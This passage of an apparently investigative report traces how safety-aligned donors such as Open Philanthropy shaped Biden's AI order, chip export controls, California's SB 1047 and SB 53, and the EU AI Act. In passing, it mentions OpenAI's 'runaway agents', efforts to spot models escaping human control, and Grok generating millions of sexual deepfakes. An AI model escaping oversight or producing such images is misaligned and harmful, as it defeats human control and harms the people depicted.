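Open Philanthropy said it made the April gift because it had been impressed with Matheny's work in intelligence research, at CSET and in the White House. By this account, the funder chose someone whose judgement it trusted and let him decide how to spend the money. The gifts were small for RAND as a whole, which has received $1.4 billion from the US government since 2019, according to the Quincy Institute. They may have mattered much more to the staff working on AI.

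It is unclear whether RAND changed the order. In September 2023, Jeff Alstott of RAND told senators that a threshold for security rules could be 10<sup>26</sup> operations, several times more than any existing system had used (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*). The order used the same number six weeks later. Cruz wrote that the order captured all six of Alstott's recommendations, but this overstates the match. Alstott wanted independent assessments of advanced models and said that the government could hold back those it found unsafe. The order only required developers to report the results of their own safety tests.

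The matching number doesn't prove that RAND supplied it, either. If RAND was already helping the White House in September, Alstott may have been repeating a number that officials had settled on. The drafts would probably show who proposed it first, but White House papers are presidential records, which the public can't request until five years after a president leaves office.

Many others wanted federal action by then. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported licensing at a Senate hearing in May. *The time to regulate AI is now*, an opinion article in The Hill, described broad agreement at that hearing among Democrats, Republicans, IBM and OpenAI, and said Microsoft and Google had published overlapping proposals. In July, CNAS (2023) itself asked for thresholds for advanced models and checks on customers who use a lot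 of computing power. The companies' support was fully independent of RAND's, but CNAS's was not, because CNAS, like RAND, was an Open Philanthropy grantee.

Biden would probably have signed some kind of AI order without RAND. RAND is more likely to have influenced details such as the reporting threshold and the use of the Defense Production Act, which gave the government a legal basis to require companies to report rather than only ask them to. Open Philanthropy's effect is even less certain, because Matheny and Alstott had both worked in Biden's White House before they joined RAND and would have known whom to call without the grants. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

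### CSET and the chip controls

The October 2022 controls on selling advanced chips to China are a stronger example of funded experts affecting policy. Matheny worked in the White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and hired Ben Buchanan, a senior researcher from CSET, according to records obtained by the Washington Examiner (*Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, 2026). Georgetown University kept paying Buchanan and the government reimbursed it each month, so taxpayers ultimately covered his salary, unlike a Horizon fellow's.

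In ChinaTalk's interview *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan described a small group that arrived in 2021 already convinced that computing power would decide who led in AI. He had argued this in *Foreign Affairs* the year before. Senior officials were busy with Covid, Afghanistan and Ukraine, but the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, heard the group out and let it proceed. Nvidia, which makes the chips, was unhappy with the resulting controls. Schmidt's commission had proposed much narrower controls on finished chips, so officials probably would not have adopted the same rules at the same time without this group.

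Open Philanthropy contributed by funding the centre where Matheny and Buchanan had worked, and didn't need to change their minds. Buchanan says he became interested in AI in 2014 or 2015 and came to believe that computing power was important between 2018 and 2020, when research showed that models improved predictably as they used more of it. That period overlaps with CSET's first years, so the centre may have helped to form his view as well as spread it. He also says that the controls made sense without any belief in extremely powerful AI, because the same chips can help design nuclear weapons and break codes.

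The Washington Examiner accepts that donors often back people who already agree with them, but says this still gives wealthy donors' preferences more weight in policy debates. That seems to have happened here. Buchanan told the paper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". His reply is a good answer to the charge that a donor directed him, but it doesn't address the complaint that a donor had paid to build up one set of experts before the government needed any.

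### Two California bills

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 1047, told Lawfare that people he trusted at AI companies and start-ups asked him to talk about safety. He went to a series of dinners and salons, and the first version of the bill came out of those conversations. In California, an outside group can sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it and lobbying for it. In a statement on the State Senate website, Wiener's office named three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice (now called Encode), and Economic Security California.

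These sponsors did not all want the same thing. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, a supporter's account, jokes that the economic group "isn't part of our conspiracy" and describes it as an ordinary progressive non-profit that wanted CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford their own. It says that someone made a deal to combine the two wish lists, and the resulting bill had a section for each partner.

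The link between the grant and the bill is also incomplete. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, but the bill's sponsor was the center's separate advocacy arm, a 501(c)(4) that may keep its donors secret.

The bill would have required developers of the most advanced models to write safety protocols, submit them to the state's attorney general and be able to shut down the models they controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). OpenAI suggested that companies might leave California, and eight members of Congress asked the governor to veto the bill. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic had objected to an early version because it would let the attorney general sue for negligence even if no disaster had happened. The final version limited such liability to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat.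 Anthropic thus won a change to a specific clause, while no one has traced a comparable change in this bill to a philanthropist.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) argued that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The bill's supporters could reply that covering small developers would have drawn even more opposition. Nathan Calvin, the action fund's lawyer, said in a statement released through the California State Senate that he and his colleagues were disappointed.

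Donor-funded advocates helped get an ambitious bill through the legislature but could not get it signed. Wiener might have written a safety bill without them, since he represents San Francisco and people in the industry had approached him. It would probably have been less detailed, and he would have had fewer people to defend it.

His next attempt, SB 53, became law exactly a year after the veto. It makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and much of its legal liability. Encode was again a sponsor and Anthropic endorsed the bill, which also drew on a report by academics whom Newsom had asked for advice after the veto. The funded groups probably helped keep the subject under discussion for two years, but the law is closer to what the governor's experts recommended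 than to what the sponsors of SB 1047 first wanted.

ControlAI, a British campaign group that also works in the United States, wrote a bill for the UK in 2026 and advised on an American one. Because ControlAI wrote the UK bill itself, its effect on the text is clear, whereas RAND's effect on policy text has to be inferred from matching numbers. But a draft is only evidence of what the group wants. ControlAI's influence on government depends on whether ministers or legislators take up the text and how much of it they keep.

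### What the funder and its critics say

In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy said publicly that his AI governance team couldn't fund some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, because Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for them. He called the boundary fuzzy and thought it might move. He said Open Philanthropy sent such proposals to other donors, who had millions of dollars available, perhaps tens of millions, and that good proposals were scarcer than money. He also pointed out that Good Ventures paid for plenty of work with Republicans, such as Horizon's.

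A critic in the same discussion replied that other donors turned down most of the proposals they received from Open Philanthropy, so anyone starting a group had a reason not to lean right. Both accounts could be correct, because people who expect a refusal may never apply, and the funder then sees a shortage of good proposals.

Good Ventures has almost never refused a grant, but its preferences can still affect which groups get money. Staff who know what kinds of grants a funder dislikes have little reason to propose them.

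The critic also guessed that a group could lose its money from Good Ventures by attacking Moskovitz in public, and thought that Open Philanthropy's staff minded criticism much less. Muehlhauser answered the wider charge of timidity with a colleague's list of staff and grantees who had criticised leading AI companies. Muehlhauser corrected the list after a reader pointed out that it included two journalists whose publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. The rest of the list shows that grantees can criticise the companies and keep their grants, but not how many others decided against doing so.

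The complaints that Open Philanthropy discouraged calls to halt AI development are largely second-hand, and Muehlhauser's statements don't suggest that he wanted to silence anyone. He has written that since 2010 he has personally believed that building superintelligence in anything like present conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone, though he is less sure once he takes other people's opinions into account. He thinks people with such views should argue for them loudly.

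But he also credits most of the concrete progress, including the chip controls and companies' voluntary safety policies, to a few dozen people who worked behind the scenes for years. An applicant who reads this will reasonably conclude that quiet, technical policy work has a better chance of a grant than a protest movement. Without anyone at the funder telling them to, they may then propose a reporting rule even if they would prefer a ban.

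The Future of Life Institute, which has an endowment and does not need to please a funder, called for a ban. Its financial independence may have made it bolder than Coefficient Giving's grantees, or its founders may have been bolder to begin with.

### Grantees who disagree

Groups with the same funder have taken different positions on major questions. The Future of Life Institute, which had received some money from Open Philanthropy, published its letter asking for a pause in March 2023. About four weeks later, Matheny gave a Senate subcommittee four sets of proposals that did not include a pause. Witnesses at that hearing argued against a pause, and the testimony quoted by Defense Daily favoured using chip controls to delay China instead. Two years later, experts at RAND disputed the deterrence plan that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety had written with Schmidt.

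Open Philanthropy's grantees have contradicted each other on whether to stop AI development and how to prevent a war over it. These disagreements are good evidence that Open Philanthropy was not telling them what to say. They are weaker evidence against self-censorship, because grantees might argue freely about policy while avoiding criticism of the funder or its friends.

Donors may also influence the debate as a whole by choosing which groups to fund. RAND, CNAS and the Center for AI Safety disagree about what to do, but all of them have proposed special rules for the most advanced models. Researchers who think the government should worry first about faulty software in welfare offices would have had to find another donor, and in 2023 few could have offered as much.

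## American philanthropic money in European AI policy

American donors have funded both experts in Europe who fear an AI catastrophe and those who worry about faulty software in welfare offices. Both groups worked on the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Parliament and the Council, which represents member governments, each adopted amendments, and the three institutions reached a political deal in closed negotiations in December 2023.

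### What the EU register shows

Organisations that want to meet a commissioner or hold a pass to the Parliament have to join the EU's Transparency Register. Companies and trade associations state their lobbying costs within a band, so campaigners who add up the entries usually quote a minimum. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024) notes that non-profits representing no commercial interest have not had to state their lobbying costs since September 2021. They give their total budget instead and name any donor who supplied more than a tenth of it. All registrants state how many people lobby for them and how much of their working time those people spend on it.

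LobbyFacts, a site that republishes the register's entries, also lists each group's meetings with commissioners, their personal advisers and directors-general. While the AI Act was being negotiated, the Commission did not routinely publish meetings with the lower-ranking officials who do much of the drafting. The register doesn't cover meetings with ministers in Paris or Berlin, which mattered a great deal for the AI Act, or ControlAI's work on a British bill.

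The groups report these figures themselves and can interpret the questions very differently. The Future of Life Institute's entry in the German parliament's lobby register declared no lobbying costs and no lobbying staff time for 2025, yet it named three lobbyists and described meetings with members of parliament. According to the same entry, the Lightcone Foundation supplied nearly all of the €38.5 million the institute received in gifts that year, so this foundation probably holds what is left of Buterin's cryptocurrency.

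### The American-funded groups

The Future of Life Institute opened its Brussels office in mid-2021, staffed by Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, a policy researcher. In January 2022 they said in *AMA*, an online question session, that they had been in touch with the governments of France, Sweden, Estonia, Belgium and the Netherlands, among others. The institute also runs a reference website on the EU's AI Act. According to Longterm Wiki, it voluntarily reported spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including salaries and a consultancy's fees. Six people did this work, equivalent to just over three full-time staff.

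The Future Society, a non-profit in Boston that develops and promotes rules for advanced AI, had a budget of €1.99 million in 2023 and the equivalent of two full-time EU lobbyists. Its entry names five donors:

| Donor | Gift in 2023 |
|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments | €750,000 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 |
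| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 |

The institute, the Silicon Valley foundation and the McGovern foundation are American, so at least 45% of the budget came from the United States. The Silicon Valley foundation manages donor-advised funds, and the register does not show which donors' money it passed on. Brakel and Uuk also mentioned the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British grantee of Open Philanthropy, as one of the few other groups starting to work on EU policy.

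Digital-rights groups get American money through a separate channel, the European AI and Society Fund, a pooled fund in Brussels that began in 2020. The Ford Foundation, the Open Society Foundations and Mozilla have contributed to it, along with several European foundations. It supports groups such as European Digital Rights, a network that campaigns on privacy and surveillance. According to AlgorithmWatch's position paper *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), the fund has also tracked effective altruism's "encroachment" into politics and philanthropy.

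The two sets of groups sometimes took the same side. The Future of Life Institute backed a statement in which European Digital Rights asked for the Act to include stronger protection against bias and discrimination. Brakel said he thought work on present and future harms could "go hand in hand".

### How general-purpose models got into the Act

The Commission's draft sorted AI by what people use it for. It banned a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and left most others alone. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, has no single use, so the draft had no rules for it. A small firm that built a tool for sorting job applications on top of such a model might have been responsible for bias in a system it could not inspect.

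The Future of Life Institute asked for general-purpose models to be included as soon as the draft came out, and wanted most of the duties to fall on their developers. Microsoft wanted the opposite. It told the Czech government, which chaired the Council in late 2022, that the Act needed no section on these models, according to Competition Policy International's *Big Tech Calls On EU Not To Regulate General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*. The rules then changed several times:

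| Date | Text or position | Rules for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's draft | None |
| May 2022 | French proposal in the Council | Developers manage risks and show that models are accurate, robust and secure |
| Late 2022 | Council's position | Some high-risk requirements, with the details left to the Commission |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | Developers deal with foreseeable risks; makers of text and image generators also disclose copyrighted training data |
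| October 2023 | Negotiators' draft | A top tier for "very capable" models, with outside audits |
| November 2023 | France, Germany and Italy | Self-regulation instead of legal duties |
| December 2023 | Final deal | Basic duties for most models; testing and risk reduction for the most powerful |

*FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Jones, 2022) announced the French proposal under the headline "France backs major FLI position" and reported that the institute had just held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants. The workshop is poor evidence of influence on France, because the assistants worked for the Parliament and France was acting in the Council. The institute's earlier contacts with the French government are more relevant, though they don't prove that it changed anyone's mind. Still, the institute was pressing for these rules well over a year before ChatGPT made them an obvious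 subject.

In March 2023 the two members leading the Parliament's work proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Members registered 67 meetings on AI that month, more than in any other month of the year to October, according to *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. The Parliament then settled for lighter duties, which the observatory attributes to lobbying by companies. The lobbying probably contributed, but Axel Voss, a centre-right member, also objected that the proposal would cover many harmless activities.

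The companies kept asking for changes after the final negotiations began. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Google and Microsoft both opposed disclosure of copyrighted training data. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles, formatted like the table the negotiators were using. The US government suggested that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

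In October the negotiators considered a top tier for the most capable models. The Future Society estimated that about ten developers would fall into it. Its staff met commissioners' advisers about the Act three times between 6 October and 30 November. Google asked the negotiators to reject the tier. Microsoft preferred rules only for the most capable models, and said so in a paper dated four days before news of the plan became public.

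By then, France had changed sides. Mistral AI, a French start-up founded in May 2023, hoped to compete with the American companies. One of its advisers, the former digital minister Cédric O, wrote that the Parliament's rules would in effect prohibit European language models. He also helped organise a letter from 150 European companies warning that the Act would harm competitiveness, as Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* recounts. Germany, which had its own start-up in Aleph Alpha, increasingly supported France. American money was involved on this side too, since Eric Schmidt was a major investor in Mistral.

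### What survived

Under the final Act, developers of most general-purpose models must document them, respect EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order.

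The Future of Life Institute got most of what it wanted from the EU's AI Act. Its declaration to the German parliament, *EU-KI-Gesetz* (Lobbyregister, 2024), lists its aim simply as regulating general-purpose models. But the duties for most models were lighter than France had proposed in 2022, and the Act did not require outside audits. The companies failed to get the copyright rules removed, but those rules mattered more to publishers and artists than to people worried about extinction.

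How much the American-funded safety groups contributed to this result is much less clear. ChatGPT gave legislators a strong reason to act, and other experts wanted the same models covered. In 2023 researchers from the AI Now Institute, Mozilla and elsewhere, with more than 50 signatories, argued that the Act must not exempt these models. The top tier looks more like the safety groups' work, because it singles out the most powerful models, which they feared most. But Microsoft also wanted the rules to cover only those models and spare the rest, so the clause could satisfy both the company and the safety groups.

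### The code of practice

The Act left many details to a code of practice, which outside experts drafted and developers can follow to show that they comply. Meta called an early version "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US government also objected to the code in a letter to the Commission.

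The institute wanted the code to require testing by qualified, independent third parties, as it declared in Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des Verhaltenskodex für KI-Modelle für allgemeine Zwecke im Rahmen des EU-KI-Gesetzes* (2025). The final code, published in July 2025, asks developers of the most powerful models for such testing, except when a model is similar to one already found safe enough or the developer has searched for a qualified tester and cannot find one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, but Meta refused.

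The code requires these developers to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They have more discretion over assessing discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights. This list is closer to the safety-aligned donors' priorities than anything in the original draft. It may also reflect the technology, since discrimination often depends on how a particular employer or agency uses a model, which the Act covers with separate rules.

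### European critics

European officials had mixed views of the institute. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told Politico in 2022 that its staff were pragmatic and expert but "sometimes a bit too worried about technology", according to an account carried by NEWS.am. According to the same account, most people thought the group had been effective, and Google and Microsoft had lost arguments with it.

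When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Uljan Sharka, who heads the Italian AI company Domyn, called his warning "ridiculous", according to 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*. But Sharka also thought it gave the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, a good opportunity to explain why the AI Act existed. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said the EU had already legislated for exactly this scenario. Officials could therefore treat the alarm as an American excess and also take credit for rules that an American-funded group had asked for.

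Corporate Europe Observatory agrees with Kayser-Bril that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. It adds that such talk gave technology companies access to senior politicians and let them make voluntary promises about the distant future. In September 2023 von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament, and Kayser-Bril treats her interest in the subject as a success for the industry.

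But the observatory's own evidence complicates this argument, because the companies it accuses of benefiting from the fear fought binding rules for the models that inspired it. They may have welcomed vague talk of extinction while opposing any duty that followed from it. In that case, the safety groups in Brussels were an obstacle to them, because the groups were asking for those duties. The observatory also relied on The Future Society's research on the irresponsibility of AI developers and its estimate of how many would fall into the top tier.

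Loi and colleagues point out that rights violations could erode democracy and leave societies unable to cooperate against a catastrophe. They argue that longtermists neglect this risk because it is harder to model than a machine that escapes control. They acknowledge that the claim needs more research, but it gives people who care mainly about extinction a reason to fund digital-rights groups as well.

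### The companies' larger budgets

Technology companies spend far more on lobbying in Brussels than the American-funded safety groups do. SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* gives the figure for the five largest American companies, and Corporate Europe Observatory the one for the whole sector:

| Who | What the figure covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | EU advocacy, 2024 | €0.45 million |
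| The Future Society | Its entire budget, 2023 | €1.99 million |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | EU lobbying, 2025 | over €35 million |
| Technology sector | EU lobbying, 2023 | €113 million |

The five companies declared nearly 80 times as much as the institute. Even if The Future Society had spent every euro on EU lobbying, the companies would have outspent the two groups together by about 14 to one. The companies' figures also cover competition, privacy and other laws, so their lead on the AI Act alone was probably smaller.

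Meeting records allow a comparison of lobbying on AI alone. By the autumn of 2023, senior Commission officials had held 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with companies and trade associations, including ten with Google, and 12 with civil society. In the Parliament, 185 of the 277 meetings that members registered were with business. These counts don't show who persuaded whom, but the critics who worry most about company lobbying have much stronger numbers to support their case.

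### Delay and simplification in 2026

In late 2025 the Commission proposed to delay and simplify parts of the Act in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory and its German ally LobbyControl said the package largely reflected the wishes of technology companies (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*). They found that 69% of the Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-profits (Soares 2026, *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). One consultation on AI had 11 or 12 participants, only one of them from civil society.

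On 7 May 2026, negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk uses that affect fundamental rights, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. They also postponed the requirements for AI inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, until August 2028. Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original law, explains in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (2026) that the technical standards were not ready and that most people thought the old date was unworkable. The deal also banned "nudifier" tools, which make sexual images of real people, after Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, generated millions of sexual deepfakes.

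The delay may last much longer for some systems, because the Act isn't retroactive. A hiring tool that goes on sale before December 2027 may never have to comply unless its maker changes it substantially. Companies therefore have a reason to release risky products early.

Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry called the wider simplification drive too slow, while digital-rights groups said it went too far. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much, called the changes mostly cosmetic in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* and said Brussels had only given itself more time.

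The delay did not cover the main duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The rules that digital-rights groups cared about most were therefore postponed, while those that mattered most to safety groups stayed in force. Money is unlikely to explain the difference, since the companies that wanted weaker rules had far more of it than either set of groups. A simpler explanation is that model developers already had a code of practice to follow, while makers of high-risk systems were still waiting for standards.

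The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the model rules, has since become the critics' main concern. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) writes that many officials in its safety unit have links to effective altruism, and describes a contest between their focus on catastrophe and an older tradition based on human rights. Such officials could matter more than any lobbyist, because they help decide which risks a developer must take seriously. But having links to the movement doesn't mean they received its money, and the office had few other places to recruit. In 2022 Brakel and Uuk had called the shortage of people working on these issues the biggest bottleneck in EU policy. Donors who paid to train such people may have influenced enforcement more than those who paid for meetings about the text.

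The Commission has also hired outside specialists to help it spot signs that a model might escape human control. They include METR, the Californian non-profit that later helped investigate OpenAI's runaway agents. The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’* (2026) notes that METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon. European taxpayers are therefore paying an American non-profit to help oversee companies it has worked with. This is a possible conflict of interest, and a register of lobbyists is not designed to detect it.

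## How funders and grantees changed under attack

American groups had more reason than European ones to respond to their critics, who by 2026 included the president. Since late 2023 the largest safety-aligned funder has changed its name, some groups have distanced themselves from effective altruism, and others have recruited conservatives or begun to organise protests. Critics see these changes as disguises. Most of the changes also have more ordinary explanations, such as the collapse of FTX or the Republican victory in 2024, so the attacks may not have caused them.

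### OpenAI's subpoenas

Most of the pressure came from hostile articles and posts. For example, a few days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) tied the groups issuing warnings to the company. OpenAI used the courts. Elon Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company, and in 2025 OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas, which are legal orders to hand over documents or testify, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it (NBC News, *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*, 2025).

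One target was The Midas Project, a watchdog with a single employee, Tyler Johnston, and an income of less than $75,000 the year before. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) reports that OpenAI asked who had funded the project, when and how much, and requested all its documents about OpenAI's governance. OpenAI also asked Encode for communications about SB 53, the California safety law that Encode had sponsored.

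Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had found it suspicious that several groups opposed its restructuring at once, and that this raised questions about "who was funding them" (Zeff, 2025, *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and the Future of Life Institute, which also received a subpoena, had taken Musk's money in its early years, so it was reasonable to ask them about Musk. It made less sense to ask The Midas Project, which had said that Musk ran his own AI company so badly that OpenAI looked "saintly in comparison" (*OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*). Encode's lobbying for SB 53 had no obvious connection to the lawsuit either. In August 2025 the court said it was reconsidering how much evidence OpenAI could seek after seeing how far the company's demands went.

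The subpoenas did some damage. Insurers refused to cover The Midas Project, and at least one cited the dispute. Many non-profit leaders would speak to Zeff only anonymously because they feared retaliation. Encode, however, found lawyers who worked for free, and the best-known targets kept campaigning. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena on 2 October and published its call to ban superintelligence the same month. Encode helped organise the AI employees' open letter the following summer.

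No congressional committee or federal agency seems to have opened an inquiry into the safety-aligned funders in 2025 or 2026. On 22 September 2026, however, two Republican House committee chairmen asked the Treasury and the IRS to investigate a different network, around Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire based in Shanghai. RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) reports their allegation that the network moved $278 million into American advocacy groups, partly through an anonymous donor-advised fund. Treasury officials were also reportedly reviewing the tax exemptions of left-leaning groups, according to a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026). The groups listed in the letter, such as the Open Society Foundations, do not work mainly on AI. Safety-aligned donors might still worry that they will be investigated next, since some of them also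 use donor-advised funds.

### A new name and more donors

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025, shortly after David Sacks attacked the "Doomer Industrial Complex". Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, gave a different reason in a Vox interview reproduced in QOSHE's *One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name* (2025). He said the organisation had always meant to advise other donors as well as Moskovitz and Tuna, but had spent its first decade increasing its giving to the pace the couple needed to give away their fortune in their lifetimes. In the new name, "co" stands for collaboration and "efficient" for cost-effectiveness, and a coefficient is a multiplier.

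The records support Berger's account. Donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million on his organization's advice in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, so the search for partners began well before Sacks's attack. The search may have been partly a response to earlier trouble, though Berger did not say so. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), the advising work had started about two years before, roughly a year after FTX collapsed and around the time of Politico's investigation.

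The funder also does not seem to have been trying to hide. Tuna and Berger announced the change in interviews. In 2024, after the first wave of criticism, Berger had written publicly that without the organisation's AI grantees, policymakers "would have been slower to act".

The new donors have done little to make AI groups less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna, because most of the outside money has gone to global health. AI's reputation may have put some donors off, but health grants are also much easier to explain to someone new to philanthropy.

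### Distance from effective altruism

Tuna said in the same interview that most of her funding partners were outside the effective altruism community. The Center for AI Safety went much further in March 2026, telling critics on X that "the less influence [effective altruism] has on AI safety, the better", according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*.

The center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy between November 2022 and early 2024. A group can take a donor's money without joining the donor's movement, but the center had an obvious reason to draw that distinction that week, when critics were calling it an effective altruist front.

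Others, such as Daniel Colson of the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had started to drop the effective altruism label by 2023. The movement had grown steadily until FTX collapsed in 2022, and Bankman-Fried's fraud gave people a strong reason to avoid the name before any White House official attacked it. The later attacks probably sped up the move away from the label.

### Recruiting conservatives

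After the 2024 election, Republicans held the White House and both chambers of Congress, so a group that wanted a federal AI law needed Republican allies whether or not anyone was attacking it. Such groups also had an audience among Republicans, 50% of whom were more concerned than excited about AI in a 2025 Pew poll, compared with 51% of Democrats.

The largest known effort is Public First Action's $15 million project to win support for AI safeguards among Republicans and conservatives, reported in July (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The conservative Bull Moose Project counted half a dozen Republican-connected lobbyists and firms that it said the movement had hired "to provide them cover". The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* quotes its complaint that the movement's staff, donors and policies remained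 overwhelmingly Democratic. Most Washington lobbies hire people from whichever party is in power, so the hiring alone is weak evidence of deception. The evidence would be stronger if the recruits had no say over what the groups asked for.

### Humans First

The fiercest argument over conservative outreach concerns Humans First, which grew out of the Center for AI Safety. Joe Allen, who had covered AI for Steve Bannon's *War Room* programme, says he began discussing a popular movement with the center's leaders, Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, in the summer of 2025. Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, and the center lent it start-up money.

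The group launched in March as a nonpartisan movement with a left wing led by Alexander McCoy, who had helped organise events for Kamala Harris, and a right wing led by Amy Kremer. Kremer is a veteran of the conservative Tea Party protests and helped organise the Trump rally that preceded the Capitol riot of 6 January 2021. Brendan Steinhauser, another former Tea Party organiser who now runs the Alliance for Secure AI, suggested her when the center asked him whom to recruit. The group's first campaign urged politicians to refuse money from AI companies and their investors.

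Jordan Schachtel, a conservative writer, soon accused the group of astroturfing, or passing off a paid campaign as a popular one. In The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, he argued that effective altruists needed a vehicle that "didn't look like it came from them". He added that nearly everyone on the group's early Instagram account had been staff of related organisations. Sacks shared the accusation in a post that drew over 21 million views, and Musk called it "troubling".

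Allen told NBC News that he had "not been head-hunted and stooged" and had worked on the subject for years. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser at Humans First, confirmed that the center had incubated the group and said Humans First would repay the loan from individual donations. They disputed Schachtel's account of the motive more than his account of the origin. Schachtel has his own interest in the matter, since he also advises Innovation Council Action, the pro-Trump AI group that names no donors.

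In April Humans First made Kremer its chair, became openly conservative and said its progressive staff would form a separate organisation. The Dossier called this proof that the group had never been bipartisan. Kremer explained the split by saying that activists who disagree about Trump don't trust a movement that includes both sides. Transformer concluded that the criticism seems to have played a significant role, which makes this the clearest case of an organisation changing its structure under attack. Allen, whom the group had presented as evidence of its breadth, left over the split.

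Kremer's Humans First has since hired several people from Trump's campaigns. In May it led an open letter asking Trump to require safety tests before companies release their most advanced models. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* lists Bannon and dozens of pastors and regional activists among the signatories, along with Steinhauser and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes the "America First" platform that the group published in October. Safety-aligned groups have long supported export controls, but visa restrictions are much more typical of Trump's supporters. Kremer's side may therefore be shaping the programme as well as presenting it.

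The protests that Humans First called for 18 July drew the opposite accusation, that the conservatives were really leftists. Townhall's *There's a Hidden Left-Wing Network Powering the 'Conservative' Rebellion Against Data Centers* (2026) summarises a Fox News Digital review, which found a Green Party chapter among the organisers and few people in footage of five protests. But Humans First had invited local groups to sign up on their own, and in many places the people already fighting a data center would have been on the left.

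At a protest in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found more than 30 people, both Democrats and Republicans, who stayed through wildfire smoke and a rainstorm. Few knew anything about Humans First beyond its name, and one organiser learned only that day who Kremer was. Residents had been opposing the data center before the national group arrived, so the campaign was largely their own.

The accusation of astroturfing is therefore accurate about who started Humans First but mostly wrong about the people who marched. The group's funding is still unclear. Kremer said in the summer that it had not yet repaid the center's loan, and she would not disclose the amount. The group did not answer when asked about other funders. Transformer published these details although it had some reason to go easy on the center, since both receive money from Coefficient Giving.

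### From advice to campaigning

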